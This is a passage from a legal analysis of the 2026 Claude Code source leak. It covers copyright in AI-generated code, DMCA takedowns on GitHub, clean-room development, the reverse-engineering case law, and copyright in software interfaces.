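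The company probably owns no copyright in any of the 60 unedited files individually. A contract can't change this. Anthropic's terms, for example, assign Claude's output to the customer, but an assignment can only transfer rights that exist. The result would be different if the AI had translated a file from code an engineer wrote in another programming language, because some of the engineer's expression could survive in the translation.

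The choice and arrangement of all 100 files could earn protection for the program as a whole. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit considered a book that both sides believed celestial beings had dictated. The court held that copyright did not cover the beings' messages but did protect the book, because people had chosen the questions and arranged the answers. The defendant had copied the whole text, including its arrangement. Anthropic and GitHub are both based in San Francisco, where federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit.

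Someone who posts the entire leaked archive is in the same position as that defendant. He has copied the arrangement and every hand-written file, so Anthropic could have a good claim against him even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code. Its claim would be much weaker against someone who took a few AI-written files, or who wrote a new program that shared only the functions of the old one. Outsiders can't easily tell which files AI wrote, because a source map doesn't record who wrote each line. A cautious company would therefore avoid all of them, though a less cautious one might gamble that Anthropic would not want to disclose its development records in court.

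Some businesses have responded by relying less on copyright. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that they are documenting engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret law does little to contain code after a leak, when the owner of unedited AI code may have neither a trade secret nor a copyright.

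### Registration before a lawsuit

Copyright exists as soon as a person writes the code. But as Sauer and colleagues explain, the owner of an American work generally can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. After a refusal, the owner can still sue and ask the judge to disagree with the Office. The owner can send a takedown notice without registering the work, but a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the resulting harm.

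The date of registration can determine whether a lawsuit is worth bringing. An owner who registered in time may ask for legal fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. Statutory damages are normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An owner who registered too late must prove its own losses or the infringer's profits. A hobbyist who gave away copies of Claude Code made no profit from them, and Anthropic would struggle to prove how much money it lost because of his copies in particular.

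To get statutory damages and attorney's fees, a copyright owner must register an unpublished work before the infringement begins, or a published work within three months of first publication. Freire describes the leaked source as unpublished. If he is right, Anthropic could not get these remedies from anyone who began copying on the first morning, except for material it had already registered. If the release on npm counts as publication, Anthropic had until the end of June 2026 to register and keep them.

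Applying to register the copyright could create problems for Anthropic. An applicant must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what people contributed. A registration certificate can serve as initial evidence in court that the copyright is valid, but a defendant could challenge it if Anthropic had knowingly left out the AI's share. Disclosing that share would give later defendants an official record of how much of the code Anthropic did not claim.

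### The United Kingdom and the European Union

When a computer generates a work with no human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from a European group that promotes free software, classes the UK and Ireland as outliers on authorship. For most AI-written programs, lawyers could argue over whether the AI's developer or its user made the arrangements. Anthropic was both developer and user for Claude Code, so it might own UK copyright in files that have no copyright owner in the United States.

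Relying on this rule would be unwise. British courts have rarely applied it. They also require a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a file without a human author could meet that test. In December 2024, the government opened a consultation on whether to keep, clarify or abolish the rule. Even if the rule survives, it would help more against people who use the code in Britain than against copies on an American site such as GitHub.

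The EU has no common rule of this kind. FSFE reports that most member states told the EU's Council in 2024 that existing copyright principles were adequate. They accepted that work generated entirely by AI gets no copyright, but partly AI-generated work may qualify if the human contribution was significant. A European court would therefore probably divide the 100 files much as an American one would, though the company would not have to register anything before suing.

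## Takedown notices and the copies they do not reach

Unlike trade secret law, copyright law gives owners a way to get files removed from a website without going to court. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice on the day of the leak, and by the next day GitHub had disabled about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then asked GitHub to restore nearly all of them.

### From notice to lawsuit

Under section 512 of the US copyright statute, a website that stores files for its users generally owes no damages for their infringements if it promptly removes infringing files when a copyright owner reports them. Congress created this protection, known as a safe harbour, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. It is valuable to a site with millions of users because, as GitHub notes in its guide to the Act, statutory damages could multiply across all of them.

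The owner starts by sending the site a notice, identifying the work and the infringing copies and stating that nobody authorised them. The statute requires the sender to swear only that they are entitled to act for the owner, but GitHub's form makes them swear that the whole notice is accurate. The procedure covers only copyright, so a company can't use it to report the loss of a trade secret.

GitHub checks that a takedown notice is complete but doesn't judge whether the claim is right. If the copyright owner objects to particular files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. If the owner says the entire repository infringes, GitHub disables it immediately. GitHub also publishes the notice, without personal contact details.

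A notice can therefore get code removed even if the copyright claim behind it would fail in court. GitHub does not ask how many of the files an AI wrote, although that could decide a lawsuit over Claude Code. A user who believes that nobody owns the copyright has to say so in a counter-notice after the removal.

In a counter-notice, the user swears that the removal was a mistake, gives a name and address, and accepts that a federal court can hear the case. The site restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues first. That is very little time for an American company that still has to register its copyright before it can sue.

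Few people contest a takedown notice. GitHub processed more than 2,000 notices in 2024, and TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* reports that users contested, or owners withdrew, only 41 of them, which kept 103 repositories online. Many of the other notices were presumably justified. But someone who posted leaked code under a pseudonym has good reason not to contest even a mistaken notice, because doing so would reveal their address to the company that owns the code.

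The main legal check on false notices is section 512(f). GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that a sender who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation that something infringes can owe damages. The knowledge requirement protects careless senders, because in the Ninth Circuit a sender who honestly believed the claim is not liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. But the same court held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* that a sender must at least consider whether the use was fair.

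Section 512(h) lets a copyright owner find out who posted something. The owner gives a court clerk a copy of the takedown notice and a sworn statement that it wants the person's identity only to protect its copyright. The clerk can then issue a subpoena ordering the site to hand over any information it has that identifies the person, and the owner does not have to file a lawsuit first.

Twitter used this procedure in March 2023, after a GitHub user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast posted parts of its source code. GitHub removed the code at Twitter's request. Twitter also asked a federal court in California for a subpoena to identify the user and anyone who had downloaded the code. It reportedly suspected someone who had left the company. Identifying a former employee is useful because they may have breached a duty of confidence as well as infringed copyright.

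Anthropic could have asked for the same information about the people who uploaded Claude Code. Those people owed Anthropic no such duty, however, and a site can only hand over the details it has, which may be a throwaway email address. Judges can also refuse to make a site identify a user. In 2022, Twitter itself opposed such a request, and a judge in the same district cancelled the subpoena, which sought the identity of an anonymous user who had posted photographs while mocking a billionaire.

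### GitHub's rule for forks

A fork on GitHub is a linked copy of someone else's repository. GitHub used to disable a repository and all its forks whenever it disabled any one of them. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the company changed this in October 2014 because forks can differ a great deal from the original. A copyright owner now normally has to list each fork it wants removed.

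Listing every fork is slow when people are copying a repository by the minute, so GitHub makes two exceptions. If the notice lists every fork that existed when it was sent, GitHub will also remove any forks created before it acts. If the original and its forks total more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them without a full list, provided the owner swears that it reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that all or most of them infringe as much as the original.

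Anthropic benefited from both exceptions after the smaller leak of February 2025. Its notice of 10 March named one repository and fewer than 200 forks, and included the sworn statement about the rest. GitHub disabled the entire network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). A second notice concerned OpenAGI, whose developer said he had extracted Claude Code's TypeScript from the official package and removed the login requirement. Anthropic listed 11 forks, and because people were still making more, GitHub disabled all 15 repositories in the network (GitHub, 2025). Five of the 11 accounts also appear in the first notice, so some people had copied both projects.

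Anthropic had to revise both notices at GitHub's request, and at least ten days had passed since the leak. Anthropic moved much faster in 2026.

### The notice of 31 March 2026

GitHub received the new notice late on the day of the leak. It covered a repository that the user nirholas had posted and nearly 100 forks that Anthropic listed, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic also said most of the forks infringed to the same extent. That statement triggered the rule on large networks, and GitHub then disabled what it called an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", as quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

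Many of those repositories contained no leaked code. Anthropic also has a public repository for Claude Code, which outsiders may fork, and people who had forked it began to receive takedown emails. One had a fork containing only skills (instructions for the agent), examples and documentation. Another, a developer known as Theo, had only edited a skill. This probably happened because nirholas had put the leaked files into a fork of Anthropic's public repository, or into something linked to one, so GitHub counted the leak and thousands of harmless forks as a single network.

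Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said this was "not intentional". Within hours, according to Jenkins, Anthropic narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the others. The correction may have restored some leaked code, because any fork that contained the source but was missing from Anthropic's list would have returned with the rest. Anthropic would then have had to find it and send another notice.

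Section 512(f) requires more than a mistaken takedown notice, so Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, went too far when he said it was not legal to file one against something that infringes no copyright. A developer suing Anthropic would have to show that the company knew its statement about the forks was false, which it did not if it had misunderstood how GitHub linked them. The developer would also have little to recover, having lost access only briefly. The claim would be stronger if it turned out that nobody at Anthropic had reviewed a representative number of forks before making the statement.

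GitHub's wording shows that one notice was enough to disable all 8,100 repositories in the network, although some accounts say that Anthropic sent thousands of notices. Jenkins puts the number of notices at 8,100, but also writes that they disabled 8,100 repositories and that GitHub received only 2,661 notices in all of 2025. GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* refers in its text to a single "copyright takedown request". The confusion is understandable because GitHub contacted each affected developer separately.

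The same figure is also a misleading measure of how far the code spread. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that GitHub had removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the source. That total included forks of the public repository, so the true number of copies in that network was lower, and nobody has published it.

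Large removals like this one dominate GitHub's statistics. Its 2,661 notices in 2025 affected 47,228 repositories, an average of about 18 each, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. But August and November accounted for nearly half of the repositories, which suggests that a few notices covered very large networks. In the first half of 2024, a single takedown caused most of a jump to 18,472 projects, according to GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform*. Yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of how often companies try to contain leaked code.

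The fork rule can also wrongly disable repositories on a larger scale. In November 2026, a notice over Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocks paid features in a gaming app, listed four files. The sender included the statement about forks, and GitHub applied the notice to a network of 102,000 repositories. Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, could find no larger case; the previous record was 9,225. The developer deleted the four files, and the main repository was soon back online with about 1,100 forks. At least some older forks stayed disabled. The app's owner had already sent notices about two other Wand-Enhancer repositories in October and about a similar tool in 2024. Takedowns often have to be repeated because a notice doesn't stop anyone from uploading the material again under a new name.

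### What stayed up

GitHub can disable only the copies it hosts. People who had downloaded the source could upload it to a host in another country or share it over a peer-to-peer network, where files sit on users' own computers and no central operator can delete every copy. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* says that people had archived the code on decentralised platforms of this kind before Anthropic withdrew the package. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The post also puts the number of GitHub forks at more than 41,500, about five times the size of the network that GitHub disabled.

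There is better evidence that the code remained available to people who wanted it. In July 2026, more than three months after the notice, Barbaste and colleagues published a study based on the circulated snapshot. It counts Claude Code's 43 tools and compares the program's internal design with that of its competitors. The study also mentions a similar one by Rombaut, which left Claude Code out because Anthropic has not published its source. Researchers could examine the program this way only if they were willing to use the snapshot.

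The Python rewrite, claw-code, also stayed on GitHub. Anthropic's notice targeted direct copies. Whether a rewrite infringes is a harder question, which a host can't settle by comparing files.

Removal from GitHub did reduce the leak's reach. PiunikaWeb reported that the leaked files were harder to find by 1 April, and GitHub is where most programmers would look first. Newcomers then had to trust copies from unfamiliar sources, which carried some risk. PiunikaWeb also reported suspicious npm packages that seemed to target developers trying to compile the leaked code. The difficulty and risk may have been enough to make casual readers give up.

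The takedown did much less to delay anyone determined to get a copy. Chaofan Shou had announced the find before dawn in New York, and GitHub received the notice late that day, so competitors and attackers had most of a day to download everything from a well-known address. Even afterwards, they needed only one surviving copy. The published notices may help them a little, because GitHub leaves the usernames in the web addresses it prints. The links stop working, but a reader of the March 2025 notice can see which accounts once had a copy and ask their owners for it.

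Some people were also easier to deter than others. GitHub may close the accounts of people who repeatedly infringe, which matters to a professional developer whose work is there but matters little to someone who can open a new account under another name.

### Hosts that ignore a notice

On 25 March, six days before the leak, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold internet companies responsible for what their users copy, ruling for the broadband provider Cox in *Cox v. Sony*. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) explains that lower courts had held Cox liable for customers who shared files illegally. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019, though an appeals court later set that sum aside. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the Supreme Court's decision the day it was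 issued.

GitHub's *Developer policy update* interprets the ruling to mean that a service is not automatically liable for its users' infringement without evidence that the service intended to encourage or materially contribute to it. GitHub has an interest in a generous reading, since an industry brief in the case cited it as a business that needed protection. But Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) also describes the decision as limiting contributory liability, which is liability for helping someone else infringe.

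A host that ignores a section 512 takedown notice commits no offence by doing so, but it loses the safe harbour for that material. The copyright owner must then prove that the host is liable under ordinary copyright law. Before *Cox*, the owner could often do this by showing that the host knew about a particular infringing file and did nothing. Since *Cox*, that knowledge alone probably won't support a contributory claim, so a host risks less by leaving the file up.

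The decision does not make hosts immune. Cox carried its customers' data, whereas GitHub stores files and delivers them to anyone who asks. An owner might argue that this makes a host an infringer in its own right. An owner can also sue for vicarious liability, which applies to a business that profits directly from infringement it could control. A site that advertised itself as a home for leaked source code would invite a claim that it encouraged infringement. Film studios suing the image generator Midjourney argue that *Cox* leaves such claims open, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026), which defends the ruling against criticism from the head of the Copyright Office, says that the ruling did not tell internet providers to ignore infringement.

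Large American hosts will probably go on removing direct copies, because complying with a notice takes little effort and keeps their safe harbour. TorrentFreak expects no fundamental change in GitHub's policy, but it does expect GitHub to have more room to side with developers. This matters most where the copyright claim is doubtful, as with a rewrite or AI-written files. Hosts that once removed AI-written code out of caution may now question the owner's claim first.

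European law puts more pressure on hosts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows of a specific illegal copy and fails to remove it quickly. A notice under the Act can concern any kind of illegal content, so Anthropic could in principle complain to a European host about trade secrets as well as copyright, as long as the leaked material still qualified as a trade secret. The UK has a similar rule about hosts' knowledge, which it kept from older EU law. These rules don't help when copies spread over a peer-to-peer network with no host to notify.

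## Reverse engineering and clean-room development

A takedown notice can remove copies of Claude Code from GitHub, but it can't stop a competitor from building a program that does the same things. Software companies have long learned from rival products by taking them apart. People discussing the leak often confuse three ideas that come from this practice.

Reverse engineering a lawfully obtained program usually involves copying it, so the engineer needs the owner's permission or an exception in copyright law. Independent creation means writing a program without copying anyone else's, and it needs no exception. Gregg and Koustenis (2026) explain in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that a copyright owner must prove both that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Two programmers who separately write the same routine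 therefore don't infringe each other's rights.

A clean room is a way of organising development so that a company can later prove independent creation. The Copyright Act doesn't mention clean rooms, and a company that uses one can still lose a copyright case if its program contains protected expression. Calling a program "clean-room" also doesn't prove that it was created independently. The developer of claw-code called his program a "clean-room Python rewrite", but Gregg and Koustenis report that the AI that wrote it worked directly from the leaked source code.

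### How two teams copied the IBM PC

IBM's first personal computer relied on a program called the BIOS, which started the machine and passed instructions between other software and the hardware. Rival manufacturers needed a BIOS that behaved the same way, or much of the PC's software would not run on their machines. IBM had printed the source code in its technical manual but kept the copyright. In early 1984, IBM got two rivals, Eagle and Corona, to stop using a BIOS that it said they had copied.

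Phoenix Technologies, a small software company, used two separate teams to develop an alternative to IBM's BIOS. Engineers who had read IBM's code described what each function had to do, and programmers who had never seen the code wrote a new BIOS from that description alone. Phoenix kept records of what passed between the two groups, took out insurance against a copyright lawsuit and sold the BIOS to computer makers. IBM never sued Phoenix over it, so no court ruled on the method.

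Phoenix was in much the same position as Anthropic's competitors today. Its engineers could read the original source, including the comments, so they risked reproducing what they remembered.

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a guide by trade secret lawyers, calls the group that studies the original program the "dirty team" and the group that writes the new one the "clean team". A monitor may check everything that passes between them. The weak point is the dirty team's description of the original program. For Claude Code, the dirty team could write that the program checks deny rules before allow rules, which is a function anyone may copy. But if the dirty team paraphrased a source file statement by statement, the clean team could reproduce protected structure without seeing the file.

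Trade secrets need more care, because a description can pass on a secret method without containing any code. The Sedona Conference therefore says the description should not use any of the other company's protected information, and the dirty team may hold such information only if the law and any contracts allow it. It also says that trade secret law does not require a clean room, and that using one does not settle whether the work was independent.

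The method is also expensive. The law firm Reed Smith says that it involves two separate teams, legal oversight, and months or years of engineering, and that accepting the owner's licence terms was usually cheaper. This expense used to slow the spread of software designs even where the law allowed copying them. It will matter much less if AI can do the work of one or both teams.

### Clean-room code as evidence

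The best-known American court case about clean-room code was between Intel and NEC, a Japanese electronics company. NEC made processors that could replace Intel's 8086 and 8088, but it had not developed them in a clean room. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the tiny instructions that control a processor's internal steps.

For the trial, an engineer who had seen neither company's microcode wrote his own version for the same hardware. Tech Monitor reported that NEC found the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. NEC argued that if someone who could not have copied Intel's code produced something like it, the hardware probably left programmers few choices. The similarities between NEC's and Intel's code would then be poor evidence of copying.

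In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, Gray (1989) held that copyright can protect microcode. He considered the hardware's limits on the programmer's choices when deciding infringement, not copyrightability, and the accused company had to prove them. NEC did so, and he found no infringement. Gray also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees had sold chips without copyright notices (Los Angeles Times, *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*). Congress dropped the notice requirement for works published from March 1989, so Anthropic could not lose its copyright this way.

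A competitor of Anthropic could use the same kind of evidence. It could ask programmers who had never seen Claude Code to write a basic agent loop, and their versions would probably be very similar. This would help defend similarities in a hundred lines of code, but it could not explain close similarities across half a million lines.

### Copying for the sake of compatibility

A clean room does not excuse copying by the "dirty team" that studies the original program. In 1992, the Ninth Circuit considered when a company may copy a whole program to study it.

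Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console but rejected a licence that would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of its games. It bought a console and three game cartridges and translated the cartridges' machine code into a form its engineers could read. The engineers looked for what the three games had in common, altered the code to see what happened, and wrote a manual describing what the console required. Accolade then adapted its own games, most of which already existed for other computers. According to its employees, the only Sega code in the finished games was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

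In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held that copies made during development can infringe even if the finished product does not. But he excused Accolade's copies as fair use because translating the code was the only way to learn what the console required, and Accolade had a legitimate reason for wanting to know. The fair use exception depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market.

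The trial judge had suggested that Accolade could have used a clean room instead. Reinhardt replied that clean-room programmers work from a description of the required functions, and that someone would still have had to translate the code to write that description.

Eight years later, the same court considered a company that had not separated studying the original code from writing its own. Connectix sold software for playing PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Its engineers bought a PlayStation, copied the BIOS from a chip inside it, and ran that copy repeatedly while they developed their product. The finished software contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that Connectix had made more copies than it needed. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Judge Canby (2000) answered that the method of study had to be necessary, not each copy, and held that the copying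 was fair.

A clean room is therefore a precaution that American copyright law does not require. An earlier decision, *E.F. Johnson v. Uniden*, supports this conclusion. *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?* (Owens, 1993) quotes the court as saying that Uniden would have faced no infringement claim if it had studied the general outline of its competitor's program and then written its own code. Uniden lost because it had copied so closely that its program contained the same errors.

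### Atari's false statement

Nintendo's console ran a program called 10NES, which rejected any game cartridge that did not send the right signals. Authorised cartridges contained a matching chip that sent them. In 1986, Atari Games tried to work out these signals by monitoring the communication between the chips. When that failed, its analysts chemically peeled layers off the chips and examined the code under a microscope, but they still could not decipher enough of it. In December 1987, Atari took a licence from Nintendo that limited it to five new games a year.

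Early in 1988, Atari's lawyer asked the Copyright Office for a copy of the 10NES source code, which the Office held because Nintendo had registered the program. The Office's rules allowed it to release such copies for litigation, so the lawyer stated that Atari was defending an infringement lawsuit, although no such lawsuit existed. Atari used the source code to correct errors in its handwritten transcription of the code on the chips.

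Atari then wrote its own program, called Rabbit, that could unlock the console. Rabbit used a different programming language and ran on a faster chip, so Atari had to add pauses to make its signals match Nintendo's. The individual instructions differed from Nintendo's, but the signals were indistinguishable to the console.

In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*, Judge Rader (1992) upheld a preliminary injunction against Atari. He wrote that peeling the chips and copying their code to understand it was fair use, since Atari rightfully possessed the chips. But fair use required an authorised copy, so Atari infringed when it copied from the Copyright Office's version, which it had no right to have, even though it could lawfully have learned the same facts from the chips. The false statement Atari made to get that version also appeared to bar it from arguing that Nintendo had misused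 its copyright, because only a party that has itself behaved honestly can make that argument.

Rader also reasoned, independently of how Atari got the source code, that Rabbit contained features a key did not need. Like 10NES, it shut down after receiving an erroneous message, and it included equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own program in 1987. Atari said it wanted to remain compatible with future consoles, but the court treated these features as signs of copying. A rewrite of Claude Code that reproduced its bugs or unused functions would have the same problem, even if whoever wrote it had obtained the source lawfully.

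### Is a leaked copy more like Sega's or Atari's?

Someone who installed version 2.1.88 from npm obtained the source in a product offered to the public, much as Accolade obtained its cartridges. Anthropic could reply that it had authorised people to have only the finished program, not the source, and that anyone who recognised the mistake was exploiting it. Rader based his rule on a Supreme Court case about a magazine that knowingly used a "purloined manuscript" of Gerald Ford's memoirs, and that description is hard to apply to a file that the owner itself distributed.

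Anyone who downloaded the archive from GitHub is closer to Atari's position. The person who uploaded it had no right to copy it, so the downloaded copy was unauthorised too, although the downloader, unlike Atari, deceived nobody.

*Connectix* included a similar incident. One of the company's engineers had downloaded Sony's BIOS from the internet, and his colleagues began working with it before realising that it was the Japanese version. Canby did not decide whether the download infringed copyright. He refused to stop sales over it because it had played little or no part in a product that itself infringed nothing, and he said that damages would be enough. The ruling suggests that a judge may hesitate to ban a program that contains no protected expression merely because its developers once had an unauthorised copy. A competitor that relied heavily on the leaked source could not expect the same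 treatment.

People who copied the leaked source would have a harder time than Accolade showing that they needed to. Accolade could not read machine code without translating it. Anthropic documents much of what Claude Code does, and users can watch the program run. Reinhardt noted that an engineer may not need to examine the code if its operation is visible on the screen. A developer who wants to support Claude Code's hooks, for example, can read the public documentation. The leaked source reveals more about unreleased features, but nobody needs to be compatible with those yet.

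Sega also argued that its programs were unpublished, which can count against fair use. The court rejected this argument because Sega sold the cartridges to the public. Anthropic has a better version of the argument because it meant to publish only the compact code.

The Atari rule may carry less weight today. It came from the Federal Circuit, which was applying Ninth Circuit law but can't bind the Ninth Circuit. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court also doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use. An npm user can therefore respond fairly well to a complaint from Anthropic that the copy was unauthorised, but has a weak argument that copying the source was necessary.

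### How Wine and ReactOS treated leaked Windows code

Wine and ReactOS, two volunteer projects, faced a similar temptation long before the Claude Code leak. Wine lets Windows programs run on Linux and other systems, and ReactOS is a free operating system designed to run Windows software. Parts of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 leaked in February 2004, and source code for Windows XP leaked in September 2020. The volunteers could have used the leaked files to answer many of their questions about how Windows behaves.

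The Wine project refuses contributions from people who have seen Microsoft's Windows source, with exceptions for a few components that Microsoft supplied to programmers. It also tells contributors not to disassemble Windows, although this might be legal under *Sega*. Contributors instead write small test programs, run them on Windows and make Wine produce the same results. This method does not need a dirty team because nobody reads the original code.

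In January 2006, a ReactOS developer said that some of the project's code came from disassembled Windows code. The project temporarily closed public access to its code, began an audit and made its developers sign an agreement on reverse engineering. It also adopted a stricter rule that the person who disassembles part of Windows and documents it must not write the replacement.

These rules go further than American copyright law requires. A volunteer project can't easily pay to defend a lawsuit, and doubts about a single file could drive away users and contributors. Fear of a claim kept the projects away from the leaked code even though Microsoft had not sued them. But the rules depend on contributors being honest about what they have read, and they did nothing to remove the leaked files from the internet. A project building a rival to Claude Code would also have trouble applying Wine's rule,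 because many developers of coding agents have probably looked at the leak.

### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

A software company can try to use a contract to forbid what copyright law allows. Harold Bowers sold add-on software for computer-aided design under a licence that prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, obtained copies and released a product with similar features. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of about $3.8 million for breach of contract. Judge Rader, who had called reverse engineering fair use in *Atari*, wrote the opinion and held that people may give up that freedom in a contract.

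Judge Timothy Dyk dissented in *Bowers*. He accepted that two companies might negotiate a ban on reverse engineering, but objected to sellers imposing one on every buyer through a printed licence, because that would in effect abolish a limit that Congress placed on copyright. In 1988, another appeals court had refused to enforce a ban on decompilation in *Vault v. Quaid*, even though a Louisiana statute expressly allowed such bans. The Eighth Circuit sided with the *Bowers* majority in 2005, in a case about Blizzard's computer games. Dyk's argument seems stronger for mass-market software, but a company that ignores such a ban takes a serious risk.

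Claude Code is available to download, but it is not open source. In its licence notice, Anthropic reserves all rights, and use of the program is subject to the company's commercial terms. In 2025, those terms barred customers from reverse engineering Anthropic's services or using them to build a competing product.

These terms probably bind a customer who accepted them when opening an account, but it is less clear whether they bind someone who typed an installation command and never saw them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to enforce terms against people who had downloaded free software without having to scroll down to the licence. The user who typed the command could also argue that opening a readable source file is not reverse engineering, because there is nothing to decode.

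People who got the archive from GitHub may have no contract with Anthropic. Its terms are most useful against rival companies whose engineers have Claude accounts, and the usual remedy is money. A contract claim can therefore deter some competitors but can't stop the code from circulating.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

American judges had to fit reverse engineering into the general exception for fair use, while the EU wrote specific rules in 1991, which are now in its 2009 Software Directive. Under Article 5(3), a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it to learn the ideas behind it. Article 6 allows a lawful user to decompile a program (translate its machine code back into a readable form), but only if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. The information needed for this must not already be readily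 available, and the user may decompile only the necessary parts. Article 8 voids contract terms that take away these rights.

A developer in France who wants to connect a new tool to Claude Code could study the running program whatever Anthropic's terms say. He could decompile the compact code only to get details that his tool needs and Anthropic has not documented. He could not use what he learned to write a program substantially similar in expression to Claude Code. Using the leaked archive would be hard to justify under these rules, because it exposes the entire program and most people who have it need none of it for compatibility. Someone who took it from a stranger's repository would also struggle to show a right to use that copy.

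The UK kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU. A long dispute between SAS Institute, an American maker of statistical software, and a British company called World Programming shows how much depends on whether courts enforce contractual bans on reverse engineering. World Programming bought copies of a learning edition of SAS's software, studied how it behaved and wrote a competing program without seeing the source code. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright did not protect the functions of SAS's program and that the licence could not stop a lawful user from studying them. The English courts then largely rejected SAS's claims. SAS also sued in North Carolina, where the licence's ban on reverse engineering was enforceable. In 2017, an American appeals court upheld an award of about $79 million against World Programming for breaching the licence and obtaining it deceptively.

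## Copyright in software interfaces

A competitor that has lawfully worked out how Claude Code behaves may also want its own program to accept files written for Claude Code. For example, a programmer's settings file might tell Claude Code to run a code formatter after every edit by attaching the formatter to a hook that Anthropic named `PostToolUse`. A rival scaffold can use that file unchanged only if it has the same name for the same point in its loop. Such names, formats and calls make up a program's interface, and American courts have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether copyright covers them.

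### Declaring a function and carrying it out

The best-known case concerned the programming language Java. This Java function finds the larger of two numbers:

```java
public static int max(int x, int y) {
    return x > y ? x : y;
}
```

The first line declares the function by giving its name (`max`), the two whole numbers it needs and the kind of result it returns. The second line, which programmers call implementing code, compares the numbers, and the third only marks the end. Someone who needs the function writes `Math.max(4, 6)` and gets 6 without seeing how the comparison works.

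A company could rewrite the second line without changing anything else. But if it changed the name in the first line, every program that calls `max` would stop working. So a company that wants to run other people's existing programs can write its own implementing code but has to copy the declarations.

### Lotus's menus

Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet of the 1980s, had 469 commands, such as "Copy" and "Print", in more than 50 menus. Users could store a series of commands as a macro and run it with one keystroke. Borland put nearly identical menus into its spreadsheet, Quattro, so that Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros. Borland copied none of Lotus's code, and Quattro also had its own menus.

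In *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc*, Judge Stahl (1995) reversed the trial judge's decision. The trial judge had found infringement because Lotus chose its words and their arrangement from many possibilities. "Quit" could have been "Exit", for example, and he thought millions of other menu trees would have worked. Judge Stahl held that the menus were a "method of operation", which section 102(b) excludes from copyright, and compared the commands to the buttons on a video recorder. If people need particular words to operate a program, anyone may use those words, even if the designers could have picked others. He wrote that program code is different because a competitor can offer the same features without copying its exact wording.

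Judge Boudin agreed with the result but was less sure of the reasoning. He saw no reason for customers to remain captives of Lotus because they had spent time learning its menus and writing macros. He suggested that courts could instead treat Borland's copying as a privileged use. That approach would not automatically protect a company that copied the menus and added nothing of its own.

The Supreme Court took the case but deadlocked in 1996, as Stahl recalled in a later opinion quoted by Occidental College. The First Circuit's decision therefore stood, but it binds federal courts only in that circuit, which includes Massachusetts but not California.

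### Google's 11,500 lines

About six million programmers knew Java when Google began developing Android, its smartphone operating system. Google tried to license Java from its creator, Sun Microsystems, but the talks failed. Roughly 100 Google engineers spent more than three years building Android and wrote millions of lines of new code. They also copied about 11,500 lines of Sun's declarations for 37 packages (groups of related functions) so that programmers could keep using the calls they knew. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google.

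The trial judge ruled much as Stahl had, calling the declarations a system or method of operation. Because Oracle had also sued over patents, the appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which reversed him in 2014. It reasoned that Google could have written its own declarations and grouped them differently, so copyright could cover both the declarations and their organisation. Stahl had called that kind of possibility immaterial.

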